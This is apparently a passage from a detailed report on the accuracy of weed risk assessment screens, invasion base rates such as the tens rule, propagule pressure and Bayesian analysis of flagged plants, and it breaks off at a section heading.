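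All of these plants had already established, which makes the test hard. The WRA would have rejected 110 of the 111, and the exception was a willow that scored 3. The study therefore shows how well the WRA ranks established plants, but not how well it separates them from plants that would have died out. The threshold that best identified the black-listed plants was 18, even higher than the 14 that worked best for major weeds in Canada.

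The strong result for black lists may be partly circular, as results for the fish kits can be, because the scores and the labels came from some of the same sources. The team used fact sheets from two European databases, DAISIE and NOBANIS, to answer WRA questions, and took black lists from the same databases. They set aside Dutch and Belgian information when answering questions about climate and introduction history, but evidence from other neighbouring countries could still influence both the scores and the labels.

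Speek and colleagues interpret the result differently. They think the WRA measures noxiousness, the effect of each individual plant, which is E in their formula for impact. The black-listed plants were on average more widespread, faster-spreading and more dominant than the rest, so the lists reflected more than reputation. Since the WRA predicted the lists well but spread and dominance poorly, they inferred that it must be measuring the remaining factor, E. Their example of a plant that lacks this effect is pineapple weed, which is one of the most widespread exotic plants in the Netherlands and more dominant than average, though nobody considers it noxious.

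The link between black-listing and undesirable traits gives this reading some support, because thorns and toxicity are physical facts. But the reporting bias in Pheloung's reference book could also contribute to the link, and the team noted that fact sheets tend to describe a weed's worst effects. They had no direct measure of damage per plant, so they couldn't tell whether the score detects noxious plants or just plants that experts already call noxious. The difference would show up only with plants that have no reputation yet.

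### Plants without a record elsewhere

McGregor's thesis, *Quantifying invasion risk* (2012), came close to that situation by scoring the same plants with and without their history. It compares WRA scores for 115 pine species with what happened to each in New Zealand and Great Britain, including many species that nobody had introduced to one or other country. Pines are hard to separate by risk because they are so alike. For instance, the WRA's question about weedy relatives helps little when every candidate belongs to the same genus.

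In both countries, the WRA distinguished introduced pines from those never introduced, and introduced pines that naturalised from those that failed to, with an AUC of at least 0.80 at each stage. The WRA did not predict which naturalised pines would spread widely. When McGregor removed information about each species' behaviour elsewhere, the AUC fell to 0.73 or less, and the WRA's success at the naturalisation stage was found to depend on that information.

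The weed score can predict which pines were introduced, even though introduction is a human decision, because people had tended to bring in pines that were likely to naturalise anyway. Some of the score's apparent predictive power therefore came from foresters' choices.

*Dispersal potential rather than risk assessment scores predict the spread rate* (Wyse and Hulme, 2021) compared ten measures of risk with the actual spread rates of ten pine species naturalised in New Zealand. Neither the WRA nor expert opinion predicted the rates, and nor did the Z-score, a composite measure of pine invasiveness based on traits. Only models of how far the seeds would travel did, and the best of these modelled long-distance dispersal from forests.

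With only ten species, a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed, so the failures are weaker evidence than the successes. Tree height and seed fall speed did not predict spread by themselves, but a model of the dispersal process did. Biology can support a prediction if the assessor knows which process governs the stage in question, and a general checklist seldom includes that knowledge. Wyse and Hulme advised against using the WRA as an index of spread risk for these pines and warned that expert assessment probably underestimates the spread of species now considered low risk.

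*The Worlds Worst Weeds Prediction and Prevention* looked back at more than 100 troublesome foreign weeds in the United States. Only one in four had been a serious farm weed elsewhere, and many had no record as weeds of any kind. A screen that relied on farming history alone would have missed most of them, though records from gardens or natural areas might have caught some. Retrospective tests tend to hide this weakness because they benefit from hindsight.

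The gap may be worse for insects and plant diseases. The National Research Council committee noted that some do little or no visible damage in their native habitats, so people there ignore them, yet they could do great harm to related plants in North America. A bad record elsewhere can also be a false alarm, since some plants with such records have entered the United States repeatedly without becoming a problem.

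Climate matching can help with such species because it does not depend on a record of invasion, but it has its own limits. Matching programs usually compare average conditions, whereas an exceptional frost or drought may decide whether a plant survives. A plant may also be missing from a suitable region because its seeds never got there. Johnson grass, which comes from the subtropics, has spread into southern Canada, far beyond the climates of its native range.

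### Whether the other questions earn their place

If history and climate provide most of the predictive power, an agency might need only a much shorter questionnaire. Hulme raised this possibility in *Weed risk assessment*, where he criticised scoring systems, statistical models and unaided expert judgement. He argued that assessors have no objective measure of the hazard a weed poses. Invasions are also complex, nonlinear and occur at several scales, so they are hard to predict even with good data. Assessors struggle to quantify their uncertainty and are subject to the usual biases of human judgement.

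Hulme's remedies included realistic base rates, consistent definitions of hazard, and training to limit bias. But he doubted these would be enough, and preferred to put more effort into planning for several possible futures and into finding and managing weeds early. Weeds suit this approach because people can survey them quickly and many spend a long time in the wild before they spread.

His doubt that even a refined system would beat history and climate match was a conjecture, and testing it would be fairly simple. Researchers would score the same plants twice, once with all 49 questions and once with only history and climate, and compare the AUCs on species that neither version had been tuned on. (AI evaluators face a similar comparison when they ask whether their tests predict a new model's behaviour better than its predecessor's rate of misbehaviour does.)

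The results so far don't settle whether history alone predicts as well as the full WRA. Pheloung's full score beat its biogeography part, 0.69 to 0.62, but on the species he had used for tuning. The pine test shows that the WRA gets worse without history, but not that history alone would do as well. The remaining questions seem to add a modest amount for plants with a known record, and to be most needed but least reliable for plants without one.

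Some agencies already use a shorter list. The Victorian Government's *Environmental weed risk screen for Victoria* covers plants newly found growing in that Australian state, because there are so many that full assessments would take too long. It combines a plant's weed history with its local performance, which staff judge from simple field measurements of distance and area. These observations replace most of the guesswork about traits, but staff can make them only after the plant has arrived.

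Machine learning is a harder test of Hulme's doubt, because an algorithm can find combinations of traits that a fixed sum of points would miss. In 2025 Rojas-Sandoval, Anglés-Alcázar and Willig published models adapted from methods for classifying galaxies and trained on more than 1,000 plant species introduced to 15 Caribbean islands. The models used data on the plants' biology, invasion history and habitat preferences, according to UConn Today's *A New AI-Based Method to Help Prevent Biological Invasions*. The models predicted invasion success with over 90% accuracy.

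Invasion history was again among the leading predictors. *Using machine learning to predict invasion success* (The Applied Ecologist, 2026) also lists adaptation to frequently disturbed ground and the ability to thrive in a wide range of environments. UConn Today adds the number of generations in a season and flexible reproduction (for example, growing from cuttings as well as seed). Traits therefore did contribute, but the headline figure does not refute Hulme, because the models behind it also used invasion history. The relevant number is how much accuracy they would lose if they used only history and climate.

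Accuracy is also an awkward measure here. If 85% of the species in a sample are not invasive, a model that clears every plant is right 85% of the time, so 90% accuracy is a small improvement. The AUC, or sensitivity and specificity reported separately, would be more informative. The models are still unproven outside the Caribbean, and Rojas-Sandoval expects that other regions may need their own.

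Studies that leave history out of the predictors show how well traits predict invasiveness on their own. *A Source Area Approach Demonstrates Moderate Predictive Ability* examined 1,402 plants native to Austria, 305 of which had become invasive elsewhere. No single trait convincingly separated those 305 from the rest. Grouped traits did better, and the best model without interactions explained about 40% of the variance. Habitat use and competitiveness were the most useful groups, and reproduction the least. *Why Are Some Plant Genera More Invasive Than Others?* used machine learning on whole genera naturalised in North America, Hawaii and the Caribbean. Biological traits explained 24% of the variation in invasiveness when the outcome was weeds in general, and 29% when it was officially noxious species.

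So traits do help predict invasion, but perhaps less than these percentages suggest. The best single predictors in the Austrian study included growing at low altitude and growing on farmland or waste ground. Plants in these places live close to people, who are more likely to carry them abroad. A trait can therefore seem to make a plant invasive when it only makes the plant more likely to be carried to new countries.

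### How many arrive, and how often

Researchers can check for this problem only if they know the propagule pressure. *Propagule pressure* (Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac, 2006) reviewed studies of what makes species invasive and habitats easy to invade, and found that only about 29% had considered propagule pressure. Where researchers had examined it, higher propagule pressure was associated with greater invasion success in 55 of 64 cases and with less in none. Only three of 13 species characteristics showed a consistent pattern.

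Invasion history was one of the 13. All six comparisons that included it found a positive association, but six were too few for the team's statistical test, so the review isn't evidence against history as a predictor. The review was also coarse, because the team counted positive and negative findings in abstracts, where authors often leave out results that were not significant.

People may instead introduce some species more often because those species establish easily. Colautti and colleagues gave two reasons to think that the number introduced itself affects establishment. Accidental introductions, which nobody selects for success, follow the same pattern. And in experiments with insects released to control pests, larger releases established more often.

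Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) combined 56 studies to estimate the size of this effect in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*. They found that larger introductions were consistently more likely to establish, though the effect was weaker for plants than for animals. It was also weaker in analyses that included other predictors, which would be expected if propagule pressure partly stands in for traits such as fertility.

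In 11 experiments with raw data, all on animals, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. Suppose ten founders have a 20% chance of establishing, or odds of 1 to 4. A hundred founders would have odds of about 11 to 4, or a chance of nearly three in four. Most of the rise in the chance of establishment happened between 10 and 100 founders. Cassey and colleagues concluded that an agency must keep releases below ten individuals to be fairly confident that a species won't establish.

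Moulton and Cropper challenged the effect in 2019 using records of bird introductions. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* re-analyses their data with a standard statistical model and finds a strong positive relationship between the number of birds released and establishment success. It also shows that pooling records for all birds can make large releases look less effective than they are. People released game birds in large numbers, but game birds establish less often than other birds for a given number released.

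Newer models can compare the influence of species traits with that of the number of plants introduced. *Predicting invasion success of naturalized cultivated plants in China* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) included propagule pressure in a machine-learning model with species traits and environmental niche. In the pine study, McGregor used a similar method and found that a species' use in forestry, the area planted and the time since introduction contributed more to naturalisation than its own attributes did. With these factors, the AUC was at least 0.98. A different analysis in the same thesis gave traits a larger role in naturalisation, so their share depends on the method.

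A border official rarely has such figures in advance, but an importer's plans give some indication of them. A pine meant for thousands of hectares of plantation carries more risk than the same pine meant for a botanical garden, yet the WRA would give both nearly the same score. A government can also limit how many are planted, though it can't change the plant's biology.

### What the newcomer meets

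Propagule pressure helps explain whether a species establishes, but it is much less useful for predicting the damage afterwards, which can depend on the species already living there. Mech, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary history predicts high‐impact invasions by herbivorous insects*, studied all 58 foreign insects established in North America that feed only on conifers. Six had killed trees across whole populations or regions. Damage from the other 52 ranged from none recorded to the death of individual trees.

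The team tested eight traits of the insects, including how many generations they produce in a year and how they disperse. None had predictive value, alone or in combination. The team then looked at 221 pairings of an insect with a North American tree it feeds on, 16 of which were high-impact, and found three useful predictors.

The strongest predictor was how long ago the North American tree and the insect's original host last shared an ancestor. For insects that suck sap, the predicted chance of severe damage peaked at about 30% when the two trees had separated around 16 million years ago. For insects that eat needles, it peaked at about 76% when they had separated two to three million years ago. In both cases, the chance fell almost to zero for much closer and much more distant relatives. Mech and colleagues suggest that trees between these extremes are edible but poorly defended, while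 very close relatives still have the defences their ancestors evolved against the insect, and very distant ones are so different that the insect does not recognise them as food or cannot exploit them.

Trees that tolerate shade well but drought badly, including most firs, spruces and hemlocks, had a 20–26% chance of severe damage from a newly arrived insect, compared with as little as 1.4% for other trees. The chance was also lower, about 1% rather than 10%, if a native insect of the same genus as the newcomer already fed on the tree. The tree may have evolved defences that work against both insects, or the native insect's predators may also attack the newcomer.

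The combined model had an AUC of 0.91, but Mech and colleagues calculated that on the same data they used to build it. They tested the separate parts more strictly, by repeatedly fitting each one to 90% of the data and predicting the rest. Host ancestry predicted well, with AUCs of 0.81 for sap-feeders and 0.77 for needle-eaters. The tree's tolerance of shade and drought had an AUC of only 0.58, and the presence of a related native insect had 0.51, barely better than guessing. Ancestry therefore deserves much more confidence than the other two.

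The finding against insect traits also calls for some caution. Only six of the 58 insects were harmful, so a trait would need a very strong effect to stand out, and data on some traits, such as fertility, were too patchy to analyse. How an insect feeds did matter indirectly, since the most dangerous degree of relatedness differed between sap-feeders and needle-eaters. Still, the best-supported predictor depends on both the insect and the tree. The same insect can be harmless on one conifer and devastating on another, so an assessor using this finding has to rate each insect against every tree it is likely to reach.

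## Counts of how many introduced species become harmful

A border agency needs to know the base rate, the share of introduced species that become harmful. Accuracy tests can't supply this rate when weeds are overrepresented in them, but the agency can estimate it by counting what became of past arrivals. The best-known summary of such counts is the tens rule, under which about one species in ten passes each step on the way to becoming a pest. Most later counts have found higher rates, but they disagree with one another, often because researchers counted different things.

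### One in ten at each step

Mark Williamson, a biologist at the University of York, developed the tens rule in a 1986 paper with K. C. Brown on biological invasions in Britain and in a 1996 book. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues describe its three steps in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (2012). About 10% of the species that people carry beyond their native range escape or are released into the wild. About 10% of those become established, and about 10% of established species become invasive or pests.

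Writers on the tens rule often use "introduced" only for species that have reached the wild. They would call a palm that never leaves a heated greenhouse imported but not introduced. The difference matters because the chance of becoming a pest depends on where the count starts. Under the rule, it is 1 in 10 for an established species, 1 in 100 for one that has reached the wild and 1 in 1,000 for an import. Quoting "1 in 100" for imports therefore overstates the rule's prediction tenfold.

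Williamson meant 10% as a rough value and allowed anything from 5% to 20% at a single step. The rates are multiplied together, so small differences at each step compound quickly.

| Where the count starts | Steps to pest status | 5% at every step | 10% at every step | 20% at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established species | 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
| Species in the wild | 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 25 |
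| Imported species | 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 125 |

A border official needs the figures in the bottom row, where the highest is 64 times the lowest. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the three steps are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges.

The tens rule was based on little evidence. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, trace it to small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens Rule*, add that no model or argument pointed to 10% in particular; the figure only expressed the idea that most species fail.

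Williamson also reported exceptions. The National Research Council committee estimated that about 10% of foreign insects establish in a new region, as the rule predicts. But it put the figure at about 33% for insects released to control pests, citing a 1996 paper by Williamson and Fitter. Scientists select those insects carefully, so they should establish more often than accidental arrivals. Importers also tend to select plants that can survive the local climate, so the exception may be a better guide to plant imports than the rule is.

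The rule became popular anyway. Jeschke and Pyšek cite a survey of more than 350 experts in which the rule was the seventh best known of 33 hypotheses about invasions. Some writers, including Williamson, also applied it to genetically modified organisms.

### What later counts found

Vertebrates fit the rule least well. In 2005 Jeschke and David Strayer studied the freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of those spread. Roughly one in four therefore did both, compared with the one in 100 that the rule predicts.

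Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, extended the count to mammals and birds worldwide. Of the introduced mammal species, 79% established, and 63% of those became invasive. The figures for birds were 50% and 34%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of introduced species that became invasive, about 50% for mammals and 17% for birds.

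Jeschke and colleagues then gathered 74 published tests of the rule, which also covered plants and invertebrates. They followed Williamson's range and counted any rate between 5% and 20% as support, but only 28% of the tests supported the rule. The rule fitted plants and invertebrates better than it fitted vertebrates, but at most half of the tests in any group supported it.

Jeschke and Pyšek enlarged the collection to 102 tests and averaged the rates themselves. More than 40% of the species that reached the wild established, and more than 30% of established species spread. The collection had too few studies for a firm result on the step from import to the wild. Harm was also commoner than the rule predicts: about one in four established species did significant damage, and so did about 16 in 100 of those that had reached the wild. (Multiplying 40% by one in four gives 10%, not 16%, because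 different studies supply each average.)

| Group | Average share passing each step of invasion | Established species that do harm | Species in the wild that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 24% | 18% | 6% |
| Invertebrates | 23% | Over 30% | 15% |
| Vertebrates | 51% | Over 30% | Too few tests |

The harm figures for each group come from only three to eight tests, so new studies could change them a good deal.

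Jeschke and Pyšek called the tens rule "a sort of zombie idea" because it persists even though evidence keeps contradicting it. They proposed a 50% rule for vertebrates and a 25% rule for other organisms, but conceded that these share many of the old rule's weaknesses, including the lack of a supporting theory. They offered no new rule for harm because there was too little evidence and researchers had defined harm in too many ways.

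*Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* reports that about 17–20 new species establish in Hawaii each year. About two of them would go on to spread under a 10% rule and four or five under a 25% rule, so an agency that had planned for two would soon fall behind if the higher rate were correct.

For plants, Pfadenhauer and Bradley compiled a far larger dataset than Williamson's, with 9,501 established species and 2,924 invasive ones. NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from the pair's research centre in the north-eastern United States, gives average invasion rates of 17–25%. The rate was as high as 33% on tropical islands and as low as 7.2% on some continental mainlands. It averaged 11.1% in the north-eastern states and neighbouring Canadian provinces, so the tens rule still works there. The centre suggests a "twenties rule" worldwide,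 but would prefer future estimates to account for each place's size and climate and whether it is an island.

### Failures that nobody recorded

Many of these rates could be too high, because people notice birds that colonise their country but may never record releases that failed. In *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012) compared their own data on foreign birds with those from an earlier study and concluded that missing failures had inflated the establishment rate. The invasion rate was also too high, because people report invasive species more often than harmless ones. Williamson had a stake in the result, which helped defend his own rule, but the bias is easy to demonstrate.

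Many failed introductions are also hard to see. The National Research Council committee considered a population of ten in which each individual has a 20% chance of surviving to reproduce. The chance that all ten die before reproducing is about 11% in any one year. For a population of 50, it is below 0.002%. A small group can therefore die out by bad luck within a few years, before any naturalist finds it.

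If people release 100 bird species in a country and ten establish, the true establishment rate is 10%. But if ornithologists know about all ten successes and only ten of the 90 failures, they will report that ten of 20 species established, or 50%, which is the rate Jeschke found for birds.

The same arithmetic gives the number of failures that would have to be missing from the record for a published rate to fit the tens rule. If every success is recorded, the true odds of establishing equal the observed odds multiplied by the share of failures that are recorded.

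| Published establishment rate | Share of failures on record if the true rate is 20% | Share of failures on record if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals, 79% | 7% | 3% |
| Birds, 50% | 25% | 11% |
| All groups, about 40% | 38% | 17% |

Unrecorded failures could account for much of the gap for birds, but probably not for mammals. If three-quarters of the failed bird introductions had gone unrecorded, the true rate would be 20%, the top of Williamson's range. For the mammal rate to be that low, 93% of the failures would have to be missing. That seems too many, particularly as Jeschke and Pyšek say that records of failed introductions are typically best for mammals and birds.

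Some records also list failed introductions as successes. A later writer repeated a claim that the 35 pairs of starlings released in Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892 had multiplied. But the first confirmed record of a starling in Oregon dates from 1943, and *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* concludes that the release failed.

Researchers can avoid missing the species that failed to spread by listing the candidates before they look at the outcomes. *The horticultural trade and ornamental plant invasions in Britain* (2007) used a random sample of 534 foreign ornamental plants on sale in nineteenth-century Britain, whether or not they ever escaped. Botanists had recorded 27% of the species growing outside cultivation, and 30% of those had established. That is about 8% of the plants on sale, compared with the 1% that the tens rule predicts.

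This is one type of plant in one country, and nurseries had presumably stopped selling plants that could not survive in British gardens. Still, both rates are close to the 25% that Jeschke and Pyšek proposed. The tens rule seems too low, at least for ornamental plants, even in a count that includes the failures.

### Which arrivals to count

Even with perfect records, researchers have to choose a denominator, meaning the species or attempts that could have succeeded. One choice is the size of the region. In Jeschke and Pyšek's comparison of Liechtenstein with the United States, a species taken to both countries several times is more likely to find a suitable habitat somewhere in the larger one.

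Counting success anywhere in the world raises the rate further. Suppose a species has a 10% chance of establishing in any one country, and people take it to ten countries. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it establishes in at least one of them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A researcher who counts attempts will report a success rate of about 10%, while one who counts species will report about 65%, from the same events. (An AI evaluator would likewise have to choose between counting models, releases and conversations.)

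Jeschke found no significant relationship between the size of an island or continent and the success of mammals and birds introduced there.

Rates can also differ between places that received the same species. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* covers songbirds at nine sites in New Zealand, Australia and the United States. Success differed significantly between the sites, even among the 13 species released at all nine. Nine species released in the United States succeeded at some sites and failed at others, and 18 of their 21 failures were at the three US sites. The starling failed in Portland but now lives throughout the United States. It is therefore a success in a count of species, but both a success and a failure in a count of releases.

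### Spread, harm and evidence of harm

In the last step of the tens rule, a species becomes "invasive" or "a pest", which are different outcomes. Jeschke and Pyšek separate them because a species can do harm at any stage. A parasite may cause damage as soon as it arrives, while a widespread plant such as pineapple weed may cause none.

Counts can differ widely even when they all use harm as the end point. IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, counts more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide, including more than 3,500 with documented harm. That is about 9%, close to the tens rule's 10%. The share is 6% for plants, 11% for microbes, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates.

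The 6% for plants is far below Pfadenhauer and Bradley's 17–25%, although they too count a plant as invasive only if it has negative impacts. Most of the gap arises because their list of harmful plants is longer. IPBES lists 1,061, which at 6% implies about 17,700 established plants. Pfadenhauer and Bradley list 2,924. If their established and invasive lists do not overlap, they have about 12,400 plants in all, of which 24% are invasive. Dividing their 2,924 by the IPBES total would give 17%. The longer list therefore raises the rate from 6% to 17%, and the smaller total raises it from 17% to 24%.

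IPBES says its numbers are probably too low. A plant's harm cannot be documented until somebody has studied the plant, so these counts partly measure how much research ecologists have done. A looser standard of evidence would include more of the harmful plants, but also some harmless ones with bad reputations.

These counts also give every harmful species equal weight. An invasive strain of chytrid fungus threatens many amphibian species around the world, but it counts the same as a weed that does minor damage in one region. Jeschke and Pyšek therefore doubt that the percentage of harmful species is always the most important thing to know.

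### Time between arrival and spread

*Mimosa pigra* is the wetland weed that counted against the sabiá because the two are closely related. It reached northern Australia around 1900. According to the National Research Council, its populations stayed small and close to Darwin until the 1950s. It then spread through the Northern Territory and became a major threat to wetlands in Kakadu National Park. A botanist counting harmful plants in 1950 would probably have counted it as harmless.

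Such delays are a reason to distrust any count of recent arrivals. Robeck, Essl and colleagues write in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* that a species' present state poorly predicts its future distribution, invasion success and impact.

A lag between when plants establish and when they spread can make the rate of spread look too low. Suppose 20% of established plants eventually spread, but only 50 years after they arrive, and half of a country's established plants arrived within the last 50 years. A count today would find that 10% had spread. This would match the tens rule, even though the long-run rate was twice as high. Researchers can reduce this error by leaving out recent arrivals, as Speek and colleagues did in the Netherlands, but the count then excludes the species that people are bringing in now.

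Some of the apparent delay may come from late detection. *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?* quotes a suggestion that the medfly, a fruit pest, had been in California for more than 50 years before anyone discovered it in 1975. Until somebody finds such a species, people counting introductions will either leave it out or record it as a failed introduction.

Jeschke and Pyšek point out that the establishment rate also rises over time, because people keep introducing the same species and some of the later attempts succeed. More recent publications in their collection tended to report higher success rates, but the trend was not statistically significant and could have other causes, such as changes in which species researchers study or which results journals publish.

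### What kind of number the tens rule is

The tens rule is a rough average from a few early counts. It doesn't explain why a species should have the same chance at every step, and there is good evidence that different factors matter at different steps. *Propagule pressure from historic U.S. plant sales explains establishment but not invasion* (Fertakos and Bradley, 2024) found this for ornamental plants in the United States. *Human activity drives establishment, but not invasion, of non-native plants on islands* (Pfadenhauer, DiRenzo and Bradley, 2024) found a similar split, although varied habitats and a warm climate favoured both establishment and invasion.

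A trait that helps a species pass one step can make it less likely to pass the next. In the British nursery sample, annual plants were more likely than others to escape from gardens but less likely to establish once they had escaped. A rate measured at one step is therefore a poor substitute for a missing rate at another.

The rates also vary by group and region. About half of introduced mammals passed both steps in Jeschke's count, compared with about one in six birds, and the invasion rate for established plants ranged from 7.2% to 33% depending on the place. These differences affect policy because economic models of whether border controls are worthwhile are sensitive to these rates.

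An agency that screens plant imports needs to know what share of imported species become harmful, but the large counts each cover only part of the path from import to harm. The British nursery sample covers plants from sale to establishment, and Pfadenhauer and Bradley's rates start at establishment. Multiplying the nursery figure of 8% by their average of 17–25% suggests that about 1.4–2% of imported ornamental plants become harmful, which is 14 to 20 times the tens rule's 1 in 1,000. This estimate combines data on one country's garden plants with a worldwide average, so an agency elsewhere should use local figures for both if it can.

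## What a positive result means when harm is rare, and when rejecting pays

The probability that a rejected plant would have become a weed depends on the screen's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate of weeds. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, calculates it from these three numbers.

### From accuracy to probability

Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. Harmful plants that the screen flags make up a share sp of all candidates. Harmless plants that it flags by mistake make up a share (1 − c)(1 − p). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the harmful share divided by the total:

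PPV = sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

Suppose importers propose 1,000 plants, 20 of which (2%) would become weeds. Across the six regional tests, the WRA has an average sensitivity of 0.90 and an average specificity of 0.70, if every plant it does not accept counts as flagged. At those rates, it flags 18 of the 20 weeds and 294 of the 980 harmless plants, so only 18 of the 312 flagged plants are weeds. The table repeats the calculation for higher base rates.

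| Base rate | Weeds among flagged plants | Weeds among cleared plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 of 312 (6%) | 2 of 688 (0.3%) |
| 10% | 90 of 360 (25%) | 10 of 640 (1.6%) |
| 20% | 180 of 420 (43%) | 20 of 580 (3.4%) |

The same calculation is easier to follow with odds. At a base rate of 2%, the odds that a plant is a weed are 1 to 49. The WRA flags 90% of weeds and 30% of harmless plants, so a weed is three times as likely as a harmless plant to be flagged, and a flag triples the odds to 3 to 49, which is the same 6%. The WRA clears 10% of weeds and 70% of harmless plants, so clearing a plant cuts the odds to one-seventh, or 1 to 343.

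A flag that triples the odds is useful, but when only 1 in 50 plants is a weed, most flagged plants will still be harmless. For half of them to be weeds, a flag would have to multiply the odds by 49. At 90% sensitivity, that would require the WRA to flag no more than about 2% of harmless plants. Raising sensitivity so that the WRA caught all 20 weeds would increase the share of weeds among flagged plants only from 5.8% to 6.4%. Cutting the false positive rate from 30% to 10% instead would increase it to about 16%.

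(Software that monitors AI conversations for misuse faces the same problem. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest will be right about fewer than 1% of its flags.)

A flag can also be stronger evidence of harm for some kinds of plant than for others. In *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, Carey Smith (1999) re-examined Pheloung's 370 test species, using published weed lists instead of the scientists' survey to decide which were weeds. By that standard, the WRA flagged every harmless species in the grass and daisy families, so a flag there could not raise the odds that a plant was a weed. Smith had few harmless grasses and daisies to test, so the true acceptance rate for them is probably above zero. Weeds in both families also tended to score higher than their harmless relatives, so a higher threshold might have separated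 them. In the legume family, she found no significant difference in score between weeds and harmless species after allowing for how closely the species were related.

Much simpler screens can shift the odds by a similar amount. Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management*, describe Reuben Keller's test of a screen on 154 foreign freshwater fish introduced to the continental United States. The screen used only climate match and whether the fish had established elsewhere. It would have flagged 74% of the fish that did major damage, 22% of those that established without any impact and 16% of those that failed to establish. The screen was therefore three to five times as likely to flag a very damaging fish as a harmless one. Fish and plants are not directly comparable, but the result fits Hulme's doubt that long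 questionnaires add much to history and climate.

### When to ignore a warning

In *When to ignore advice* (1999), Smith, Mark Lonsdale and Jim Fortune concluded from this arithmetic that if weeds are rare enough, an agency may do better to ignore even an accurate screen and let every plant in.

Smith's thesis explains the reasoning with a weather forecaster who is right 90% of the time in a place where it rains on 1% of days. Over 1,000 days, the forecaster predicts rain on nine of the ten wet days and on 99 of the 990 dry ones. It rains on only about 8% of the days when rain is forecast. Smith wrote that people would do better to ignore the forecast unless they were "morbidly afraid of rain".

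That exception matters because fear of the outcome is sometimes reasonable. The argument came from work on earthquake prediction, where missing an event does far more harm than getting caught in the rain. Schulze, Brookshire and colleagues (1990) had already argued in *Should We Try to Predict the Next Great U.S. Earthquake?* that the value of such predictions depends on the chance of false predictions as well as the chance of success.

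Suppose a damaging earthquake strikes a city in one month out of 1,000. A forecaster predicts 90% of these earthquakes but raises a false alarm in 10% of the months without one. Over 1,000 months, the city can expect about 100 false alarms and 0.9 correct warnings. Evacuating at every warning is worthwhile only if evacuating before an earthquake prevents more than about 110 times the harm that an evacuation causes. A city might reasonably decide that it does, even though more than 99% of the warnings are false.

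Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune reviewed published estimates of the base rate for plants and found a range from 0.01% to 17%, with 2% the most likely value. If the screen's sensitivity and specificity stay at the values used above, about 0.03% of flagged plants would be weeds at the bottom of that range and about 38% at the top.

In her thesis, Smith used a narrower range of base rates for plants that people import on purpose. She assumed that 20% of them establish, the top of Williamson's range, because growers look after them. Published estimates that 10% or 28% of established plants become weeds then gave her base rates of 2% and 5.6%. If a screen is 85% accurate on both weeds and harmless plants, 10% of the plants it rejects would have become weeds at the lower base rate, and 25% at the higher one. For at least half of the rejected plants to be ones that would have become weeds, the screen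 would need to be 98% accurate at the lower base rate and 94% accurate at the higher one.

Smith also noted that 85% was generous, since by her count the WRA accepted only 54% of harmless plants. With that specificity and a 2% base rate, fewer than 4% of flagged plants would be weeds.

Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, thought the base rate could explain a long-standing disagreement. The ecologist Crawley had called attempts to predict invasions futile, while the designers of screening systems were reporting high accuracy. Both could be right, because when harm is rare, even an accurate screen's predictions of harm are mostly wrong.

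Lonsdale also suspected that the accuracy figures were too high. Besides the problem of assessors who already know the outcome, he pointed out that some tests exclude species with too little published information. Assessors in these tests may also rely on descriptions from countries the plant has invaded, where it often grows more vigorously than at home because it has left its pests and diseases behind. A border official assessing a new plant may have only descriptions from its native range.

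### A probability for each score

The calculations so far treat every flagged plant alike, whether it scored 1 or 25. Lonsdale later worked with Peter Caley and Pheloung to estimate a separate probability for each score. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung (2006), in *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness*, needed to correct for the fact that 286 of Pheloung's 370 test species were weeds. They did so by resampling:

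1. Draw a base rate at random from a distribution that peaks at 2%, averages about 5% and rarely exceeds 17%.
2. Draw species at random from the 370, allowing repeats, so that weeds appear at roughly that rate instead of 77%.
3. Fit a curve that gives the probability of being a weed at each score.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, average the curves and use their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

The average probability was 2.0% for a plant with a score of 1 and 6.4% for a plant with a score of 5. The team set the rejection threshold at a score of 6. The 95% interval for a score of 5 was wide, from zero to 26.3%, partly because nobody knows the base rate and partly because the sample had only 84 harmless plants.

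Since the base rate averaged about 5% in this exercise, a score of 5 barely changes a plant's probability, and a score of 1 lowers it. Calling both plants "flagged" wrongly implies that their scores are evidence against them.

The probability rose steeply for higher scores. Hardly any harmless plants in Pheloung's sample scored above 7, so a plant with a very high score looked almost certain to be a weed. That part of the curve is less reliable, because a sample of 84 can easily miss the kinds of harmless plant that score high, and the Canadian test had many of these.

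Caley and his colleagues therefore criticised the 1999 paper for pooling the plants that the WRA rejects with those it sends for further evaluation. In the Florida test, the WRA rejected 92% of invaders and 8% of non-invaders, and sent another 19% of non-invaders for further evaluation. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 plants were weeds, the WRA would reject about 18 weeds and 78 harmless plants, so 19% of its rejections would be weeds. The group sent for further evaluation would contain about 186 harmless plants and at most two weeds, or fewer than 1%. Pooling the two groups gives 7%, which is too low for the rejected plants and too high for the others.

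### The cut-off for rejection

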